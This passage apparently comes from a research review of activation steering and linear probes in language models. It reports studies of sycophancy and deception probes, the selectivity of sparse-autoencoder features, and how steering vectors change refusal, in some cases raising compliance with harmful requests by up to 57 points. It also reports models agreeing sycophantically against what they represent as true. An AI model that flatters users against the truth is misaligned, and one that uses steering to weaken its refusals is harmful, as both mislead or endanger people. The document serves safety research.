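Both successful studies included cases that normal data lack, such as genuine agreement and refused harmless requests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows what can happen without such cases. Buchan built a steering vector for Llama 3 8B from the difference between disagreement and agreement, whether or not the user was right. Before steering, the model agreed about equally often with statements on which it was sycophantic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and its opposite, and with true statements such as "the Earth is round". The vector cut sycophantic agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with true statements by 14%. A test that used only opinions or false claims would not have revealed the drop for true statements. In the notation above, the vector is close to −a and contains little of f.

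Narrow definitions also helped. Vennemeyer and colleagues' definition of sycophantic agreement largely rules out ignorance, politeness or a real change of mind as explanations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) goes further by using exactly the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", in both members of a pair and changing only whether the user's claim is true, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the reply's style. But a good score on a narrower definition is weaker evidence about sycophancy in general.

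No single layer is best for telling all concepts apart. In Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement are farthest apart around layer 25 and move partly back together in later layers. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are tightly coupled in the middle layers and farthest apart in the late ones. A developer who picked a layer based on one pair of concepts could therefore choose badly for another pair.

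Results also depend on when the activation is read. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used the activation just before a model's second answer to try to predict whether the model, having first answered correctly, would give in when the user pushed back. Their first direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best result on new questions was 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other. The same method detected perfectly whether the user had pushed back.

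Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activation at the end of the reply, when the model has already agreed, which is an easier task. Their models were also larger. A probe might therefore detect sycophancy in a finished reply but fail to predict it beforehand.

### How many kinds of sycophancy are there?

Sycophantic agreement may be separate from praise, and it might divide further into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared steering vectors for these two behaviors. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction in Gemma 3 12B, with a cosine of 0.84, but were nearly orthogonal in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of −0.11.

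Probes showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, a probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama, the scores were 0.61 and 0.92. Each model wrote its own replies, so some of the difference may come from the texts rather than the models. Still, a developer can't assume that two behaviours that are separate in one model are separate in another. A probe trained on both kinds scored at least 0.92 in both models, so one probe can detect both even when their directions are separate.

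Different kinds of pressure from the user can also cause sycophancy through different parts of the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied questions that a model gets right on its own but wrong once the user suggests an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion begins to affect the final token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model settles on an answer only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, carries the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on the same questions when the user gave no opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible.

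Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive: keeping the peace through warmth, seeking approval, or avoiding conflict. They tested Gemma 2 9B in 948 social situations, using a different persona prompt for each motive. From layer 14 on, probes distinguished the motives perfectly, but a language model that read only the replies identified the right condition 57.8% of the time.

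This doesn't show that the model has three mechanisms. The personas differ in wording, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the wording of the prompt, as in Noël's work on evaluation awareness. Accuracy was still 96.7% without persona prompts, but the situations differed, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be picking up regularities in those texts. The three motives also share a dominant direction and differ only in smaller components, and with thousands of dimensions, a probe can find almost any consistent difference between two sets of texts. A stronger test would be to use steering to turn one kind of sycophancy into another, which Jain and colleagues leave to future work.

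### Deception is still missing

No published study appears to test every combination of deception, sycophancy and harm. Existing data often merge the concepts. In one dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026), the sycophantic reply counts as deceptive even when it states nothing false. For example, a user claims that stretching prevents all injuries, and the reply calls this "such a smart approach". A probe that did well on this dataset alone might be detecting only flattery.

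Sycophancy and deception are hard to separate partly because of how they are defined. Von Klinski and colleagues' study defines a lie as any answer that contradicts what the model would normally say. By that definition, every sycophantic agreement is a lie, so nobody can collect examples of sycophantic agreement without deception. Sycophantic praise is easier to separate from deception, since a model can flatter someone while telling the truth.

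Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to deception. Suppose the sycophantic agreement direction is the sum of an agreement direction a and a falsehood direction f, which are perpendicular and equally long. Its cosine with f is then 0.71, so a deception probe that used f to detect falsehood would respond strongly to sycophantic agreement.

The direct evidence is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes transfer well between most kinds of statement but fail on sycophantic lies, and that training a model to be a chat assistant moves its representations of these lies further from those of other falsehoods. This suggests that the falsehood signal in a sycophantic reply is partly specific to sycophancy. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well, so they also share some of the signal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree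 Anyway* (2026) describes a circuit that sycophancy and lying share. These findings are compatible if a model uses some of the same components to produce both behaviours but represents them in partly different directions.

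## Does a direction that reads one concept cleanly also steer only that concept?

A direction that reads one concept cleanly often steers others too. Vennemeyer and colleagues' sycophancy vectors mostly changed one behaviour at a time, but adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also made a model refuse. When two concepts overlap, geometry alone predicts a gap between reading and steering. Mueller and colleagues ran the most direct test. They measured how cleanly their tools read four concepts, then steered one concept at a time and measured how much the others changed.

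### Four labels on every sentence

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates labeled sentences, so nobody has to judge which concepts a sentence contains. Every sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. By repeating some of the 382,459 training sentences, the researchers could set the correlation between positive sentiment and science anywhere from 0 to 1.

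The experiments used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In both, each linear probe was almost always right about its own concept and no better than chance on the other three. The probes got worse only when the training correlation between science and positive sentiment passed 0.5. When the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes' performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

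### Sparse autoencoders

For the steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of strengths:

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f usually has many more entries than h, but most of them should be zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, up to a constant:

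h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

A feature is a strength f paired with a direction d. Training penalizes the error in the rebuilt activation and the sum of the strengths, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognizable concept, even if the model stores its concepts in superposition. To steer, a researcher changes the strength of one feature and passes the rebuilt activation to the next layer.

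The study compared several SAE designs. The ReLU SAE works as described above, the Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest strengths, and the shift SAE is trained on the differences between pairs of activations.

No SAE feature tracked its concept as closely as a probe did, but most features predicted only one concept. The main shortcoming was that each concept was spread over many features. When a probe was limited to a small number of features, it generally needed about ten before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might have too little effect on its target but would not affect the other concepts.

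### What steering changed

They took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest strength in the training data. A separate probe on the model's last layer then measured how far the log-odds of every concept value had moved. (For a probability p, the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so they can keep rising when p is already close to 1.)

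Two ratios summarize the results, both ignoring the direction of each change:

selectivity of a feature = change in its own concept / total change in the other concepts

independence of a concept = change caused by its own feature / total change caused by the other concepts' features

A feature has low selectivity if it moves many concepts, and a concept has low independence if many features move it. These are the averages:

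| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

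A selectivity of 0.25 means that the other concepts together moved four times as far as the target. Some features did much better than average. The most selective one, in a shift SAE on Pythia, scored 1.29.

These ratios are lower than they would be on Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, which divides by the largest side effect. Here the denominator adds up changes in as many as nine concept values, and a shift towards the past tense can count twice, once as more "past" and once as less "present". If eight other values share the change equally, a selectivity of 0.25 means that each moves half as far as the target, which is still a large side effect. Some of it may come from the strength of the intervention, since five times the highest natural value is far outside what the later layers normally receive.

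Correlated training data doesn't seem to be why these features aren't selective. As the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average selectivity of the Top-K features fell in Pythia but rose in Gemma, and most of the other averages changed little or improved. Balancing the examples helps probes a good deal, but it probably would not have made these features selective.

Mueller and colleagues steered only with SAE features, although the probes read individual concepts most cleanly. Their result shows that a feature can predict one concept even when steering with it changes several. They did not test how selectively the probes' directions would steer.

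Buchan found a similar mismatch in a safety setting, with the vector that reduced agreement with true statements as well as sycophantic agreement. At the layer where Buchan steered, the activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different directions. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of directions, their similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both sets, so it didn't separate the two kinds of agreement even though the activations did. This failure is specific to one way of building the vector, which contrasted agreement with disagreement regardless of whether the statement was true. Vennemeyer and colleagues built their vectors from examples that separated the two kinds of agreement, and those vectors steered each kind mostly separately.

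### Additive and unselective at once

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the side effects could come from features interfering with one another in the later layers. They steered two features in the same run, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the natural maximum, and compared the resulting changes in "science" and "positive" with the sum of the features' separate effects. The sum explained 98% to 100% of the variation in the actual changes (R² between 0.98 and 1.00) for every SAE in both models, even when the training correlation was 0.9.

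An invented example shows how effects can add up exactly without being selective. The numbers are changes in log-odds:

| Intervention | Positive sentiment | Science | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment feature | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Science feature | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Both features | +3.0 | +3.5 | −2.5 |

The bottom row is exactly the sum of the other two, so R² would be 1. But the sentiment and science features each have a selectivity of only 2.0/(1.5 + 1.0) = 0.8. Their side effects also add up. Neither feature targets tense, yet using both changes tense more than either feature alone changes its own target.

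We would see this pattern if the later layers respond roughly linearly to the added vectors. Each vector's effect on a given concept would then stay about the same whatever other vectors the researcher adds, but the vector could still affect concepts it wasn't meant to change.

Some of the near-perfect scores were close to guaranteed, because the researchers trained the shift SAEs on the model's last layer, the same layer the measuring probe uses. When two vectors are added there, a linear probe's log-odds change by the sum of their separate effects, whatever the vectors are. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs provide better evidence because they are in the middle of the model, so about half of its layers process the change before the probe measures it.

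Additive effects are useful even when they aren't selective, because a developer who has measured the side effects might be able to cancel them. In the example, applying the sentiment feature at 1.6 times its strength and the science feature at −1.2 times changes positive sentiment by 3.2 − 1.2 = +2.0, science by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and past tense by −1.6 + 1.8 = +0.2. This works only if effects scale with strength and reverse when the strength is negative, and Mueller and colleagues tested only positive strengths.

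It's unclear how much of this applies to safety behaviours, because voice and tense are much simpler than deception and the sentences come from an artificial grammar. The effects are measured as changes in a probe's reading, not in the text the model writes. The researchers did check a few generated texts. For example, when they steered Gemma with a science feature, it continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who has congenital heart disease. But they didn't score the side effects in such texts, and several safety vectors applied together may lose some of their effect on a model's replies even if the changes in log-odds add up.

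### Features that detect and features that control

Perhaps Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. They chose each feature because it was active when a concept appeared in the text, but the model may not use that feature to produce the concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call these two roles "input features" and "output features".

Both scores use the 20 words that rank highest when a feature's direction is compared directly with the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. The output score is how much more likely a word from the list becomes when the feature is amplified while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience,".

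In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. One early feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strengths and produced "school school school" at higher ones. A later feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

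Arad and colleagues improved steering on a standard benchmark by dropping features with low output scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the average benchmark score rose from 0.293 without this filtering to 0.546 with it at layer 20 (1.9-fold), and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2-fold). They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with lower scores that other researchers had published. The output score also depends on a concept having characteristic words, and deception, unlike hair, mostly lacks them.

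Features can give better control over a concept without having fewer side effects. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final probe, the changes in log-odds were generally much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. This makes sense because the features were chosen for a large effect on the target, regardless of what else they do.

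Activity on ordinary text can be a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers an output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, switched off single features in four combinations of model and SAE, and predicted the effect of each in two ways. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in the activation. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier ones, which may be why it did worse than chance.

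Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that two models could behave identically on all ordinary texts and still respond in opposite ways to the same steering vector. This is possible because steering can push an activation in a direction that none of the texts do. Unless something else rules out such a difference, no statistic computed from the texts alone can determine what steering will do.

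Steering improves slightly when feature selection accounts for how features relate to one another. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that SAEs often split a concept into several similar features, some of which steer well despite low activity scores. Including these similar features raised the success rate for making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% with one selection method, though most of the other gains were smaller.

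A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the model's next-word scores changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features associated with stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects than features that help copy a word from the prompt, where the right output changes every time.

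Buchan's vector was also inconsistent across prompts. At the same strength, it cut agreement with true statements by 3 percentage points when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends, but by 30 points when the prompt was neutral. A developer who had tested only the casual prompt would have thought the vector fairly selective.

### The best detector and the best steering vector

Bajwa and Poesio compared reading and steering for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. High-stakes awareness concerns whether a conversation could have serious real-world consequences. One training pair contrasts a request to help design a park with a request to assess the risk of a dam failing. Earlier studies had suggested that logistic regression gives better detectors and the difference of means better steering vectors, but those studies used different models and measures.

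To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the activations on that transcript, and asked whether the behaviour was present. A score of 0 means that steering didn't change the model's answer. A score of 1 means that the answer moved as far as the usual gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. On data unlike the training examples, the best results were:

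| Behaviour | Best detector | AUROC | Best steering vector | Score at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.722 | Difference of means | 0.35 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.774 | Difference of means | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression with learned token weights | 0.77 |

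(The deception steering score comes from role-played lies. On the other deception test set, no vector moved the score by more than 0.09.)

The pattern therefore holds for deception and high stakes but reverses for sycophancy. It is clearest for high stakes, where the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.737 and the ordinary logistic regression vector had a steering score of only 0.32. For deception, the detectors' AUROCs were close, at 0.722 for logistic regression and 0.679 for the token-averaged difference of means, and their confidence intervals overlap.

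Bajwa and Poesio trace part of the reversal to the sycophancy data. The replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in …", so a sycophantic and a candid reply usually differ only in the last word. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference. The version of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight can concentrate on the answer, which would help its direction steer. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token difference of means, even though it was the best sycophancy detector. If it was also the best steering vector, which it might have been, there would be no reversal.

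The best layers for detection and steering also differed for some concepts. Deception was easiest to detect at layer 12 and easiest to steer at layers 11 to 15. But high stakes and sycophancy were easiest to detect at layers 20 and 19, respectively, and easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. A developer who steers at the layer where a probe scores highest could therefore be intervening too late in the model.

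*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with emotions in models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27, the best layer for reading, had no more effect than a random vector. Steering at four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect, but that comparison changes the number of layers as well as their position. Steering at layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27, but its confidence interval just included zero. In one of the three models, the best reading layer came before the best steering layer, so the best steering layer is not always the earlier one.

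Bajwa and Poesio's scores so far measure the model's answers about a transcript. They also had the model write its own replies under steering, and another language model rated these from 1 to 10. On the less familiar deception and high-stakes data, the ratings barely changed, even where the transcript score changed a lot. On arithmetic questions, the difference of means at a strength of 1 lowered the transcript score for sycophancy by 0.92 but raised the rated sycophancy of the replies from about 1 to 9.42. The replies were also much less coherent, with a coherence rating of 4.17. No other vector or strength made the replies much more sycophantic, so the difference of means was the stronger steering vector for sycophancy on this measure too.

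These figures don't measure selectivity, because Bajwa and Poesio tracked only the behaviour that each vector was meant to change. A deception vector that worked well could also have made the model more sycophantic. They also steered only text that lacked the behaviour, while a safety team would usually want to remove an existing behaviour.

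## How far does steering one behaviour change other safety behaviours?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their sycophancy vectors had small side effects, but they tracked only a few behaviours. Ong and colleagues tracked 67, and the average vector changed between 22 and 33 that it wasn't meant to change. The effect on safety behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, varies with the vector, the model and the benchmark.

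### Measuring every behaviour against every other

The 67 behaviours include empathy, writing unit tests, detecting harmful intent and strictness in refusing. For each behaviour in each of three models, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was built for, which left 52 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured side effects on all 67 behaviours.

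The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The researchers used 96 prompts of six kinds, from vague requests such as "Book me a flight" to borderline-harmful ones. The variety matters because a change in refusal can only show up on prompts the model might refuse. For each behaviour, they steered the model at five strengths on every prompt, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and sampled four replies at each strength. Another language model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. In total, there were about 128,000 replies for each steered model.

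For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores s at the different strengths α:

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the entry in the matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths gives the total effect. Suppose refusal scores average 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is 0.1 and the range is 4 wide, so the total effect is 0.4 points.

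The effect was statistically significant in 33% to 50% of the pairs after correcting for the thousands of tests. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for harmful-intent detection changed 9.

Ong and colleagues also steered with random vectors to check whether any disturbance would cause these changes. Scores moved by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That is far below the 0.10 to 0.12 points the study could detect, but the control covered only six cells with one random seed. Two matrices built from separate halves of the prompts are more reassuring, because they ranked the effects similarly, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

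The scores are less certain. When one of the researchers rated replies without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings agreed well on only 4 of 15 behaviours, including detection of harmful intent.

### One pattern behind much of the change

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from volunteering suggestions, examples and background to giving only short answers. The strongest side effect in Gemma-3-4B fits this pattern. Steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted the scores for length, so a judge's preference for long replies doesn't fully explain it.

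Still, for about half of the individual side effects, most of the change came from something else. The safety behaviours were only weakly tied to elaboration in the two Gemma models, but refusal strictness was strongly tied to it in Qwen. A vector meant only to change how much Qwen writes could therefore also change how it handles risky requests.

### Why cosine similarity misses most side effects

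A developer might hope to spot side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. Ong and colleagues tested this on behaviours they had left out when fitting the relationship:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variance explained by cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Variance explained by the best variant of cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

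The best variant differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the matrix they are trying to avoid measuring in order to choose it. Simple geometry may not even predict how well a vector works on its own target. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how strongly steering produced the behaviour.

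A cosine can't fully predict side effects, because they often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. A cosine, like any symmetric measure, gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get at least one sign wrong here. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. A stricter test confirmed 39 of 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen, so they are unlikely to be flukes.

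Asymmetry explains only part of cosine's poor performance. Ong and colleagues' figures imply that an ideal symmetric measure could account for up to about 60% of the squared effects in the Gemma models and 65% in Qwen. Cosine accounts for far less, so it also misses much of what the two effects in a pair have in common.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' own method predicts side effects from ordinary text, without steering the model:

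1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies and have the judge score them on every behaviour. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five further on.
2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r at the later layer to predict the judge's score.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by W to estimate what it will look like at the later layer, and score the result with the probe:

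forecast = (Wv) · r

A positive forecast means that steering should strengthen the measured behaviour, and a negative one that it should weaken it.

This method can predict opposite signs because it uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other. Take an invented case with two numbers per activation, in which W changes nothing:

| | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
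| Uncertainty disclosure | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness changes uncertainty disclosure by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5. Steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, and we would have predicted from it that neither would affect the other behaviour.

The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured effects they had held out. The tenth of forecasts with the largest predicted effects had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

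Cosine did nearly as well on its own most extreme tenth, with 66% to 75% of signs right, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. So a very high or very low cosine gives some information about the direction of a side effect, even though cosine explains little of the matrix overall. The forecasts also work for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector, and they rank side effects better. For a new steering vector, their average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91.

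The forecasts are poor at finding the largest effects. The top tenth of forecasts contained only 18% to 23% of the top tenth of measured effects, compared with about 10% for random selection. The size of an effect depends more on the behaviour being measured, which explains 34% to 49% of the variation, than on the behaviour being steered, which explains 5% to 15%. A developer looking for large changes would do better with a list of behaviours that generally change a lot under steering than with these forecasts, if someone has already measured those behaviours.

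### Refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and bias

Most of the 67 behaviours have little to do with safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on those that do. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and then tested the models on 18 datasets. (They suppressed refusal to measure how fragile it is. Steering the other way tends to make a model refuse everything.)

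The table gives the typical side effect in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared change:

| Steered | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Suppressing refusal worsened "social behaviours", which here means sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. Sycophancy was among those that worsened significantly. Scores on the reasoning tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

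Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total side effect by this squared measure but a smaller share by count (515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change), so they were also larger on average. The clearest exception was on two honesty tests, one on common misconceptions and one on whether the model distorts an opinion when rephrasing it. Suppressing refusal changed these scores by 6.6 points, mostly for the better.

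The table is not a fair test of whether steering refusal affects hallucination more than steering hallucination affects refusal, though its numbers point that way. The best methods suppressed refusal strongly, while hallucination steering often had little effect even on hallucination. The unsteered models also complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so refusal had almost no room to improve. The table averages over all five methods, including some that barely suppressed refusal, so it probably understates the side effects of the methods that worked.

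The side effects also differ between models, which the averages don't show. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse on a test of explicit bias but hardly changed Qwen's result. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias. In Llama, two of the methods for steering towards better moral judgement also increased both kinds of bias. So a side effect measured in one model is weak evidence about another, even when the effect seems intuitive.

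Siu and colleagues scored replies of at most 64 tokens. Their judge's ratings of social behaviours match human ratings only moderately well, and they treat those results as trends rather than precise measurements.

### Vectors that change refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked at refusal in more detail in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. None of the vectors was built to change refusal. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, plain or with simple wording designed to get around a refusal, and counted how often the models complied.

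Some vectors weakened refusal, raising the compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points, and others strengthened it, lowering the rate by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain requests, so a test that used only plain requests would miss much of the problem. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models more compliant, as one might expect. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more, which is harder to explain from its meaning.

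Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the steering vectors' overlap with the usual refusal direction, which is the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Under one kind of attack, a vector's cosine similarity with this direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in its effect on compliance in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest model.

Ong and colleagues did not find this relationship. If it held, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal would be clearly positive, but in their three models it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. All three confidence intervals include zero, and none extends above 0.19. Differences in models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B.

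The studies measured different things, though. Li and colleagues counted compliance with clearly harmful requests under attack, while Ong and colleagues scored strictness on a mixture of ordinary and borderline prompts. Li and colleagues also used far fewer vectors, about nine judging by their p-value for the smallest model, compared with 46 to 51 in the other study. In a set that small, a few vectors with large positive or negative overlaps can produce a very strong correlation. Perhaps a large overlap with the refusal direction is a warning sign, while a small one is weak evidence either way. In any case, a developer can't treat a low cosine as proof that a vector is safe.

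### Steering during training

Side effects can also outlast the steering. In preventative steering, a developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait while training a model on data that would teach that trait, then removes the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the developer hopes the model won't learn it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried this with hallucination and sycophancy in three models. With the hallucination vector, refusal changed more than hallucination did:

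| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering | Hallucination score with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, training raised the trait scores to 89–100%, so hallucination fell by at most 30 points. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 points. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. General knowledge scores and coherence hardly changed, so neither measure would have revealed the effect.

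As a side effect, steering made the models safer, at least compared with the same training without steering. But the hallucination data had probably damaged refusal. In the unsteered Llama, 61% of harmful requests succeeded after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from preventing this damage. That would also help explain why hallucination steering hardly affected refusal in Siu and colleagues' study, where the models had no such damage to prevent.

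For sycophancy, the benchmarks gave conflicting results in every model. In Llama, the success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate did not change, a third benchmark improved from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run with no confidence interval, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Still, developers who each used only one of these benchmarks could have reached opposite conclusions.

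### Shared refusal directions or later layers?

There are two main explanations for why an unrelated steering vector changes refusal. The vector may overlap with a small set of directions that control refusal, or it may have no such overlap and later layers turn part of it into a change in refusal. If we know those directions, removing them from the vector should eliminate the side effect under the first explanation but not under the second.

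It mostly survives when researchers remove only the usual refusal direction. Doing so reduced the average change in compliance by just 11% to 25% in Li and colleagues' six models. They suggest both explanations for what remained. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, followed this up by searching for a better direction to remove. They trained it to restore refusal while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests:

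| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

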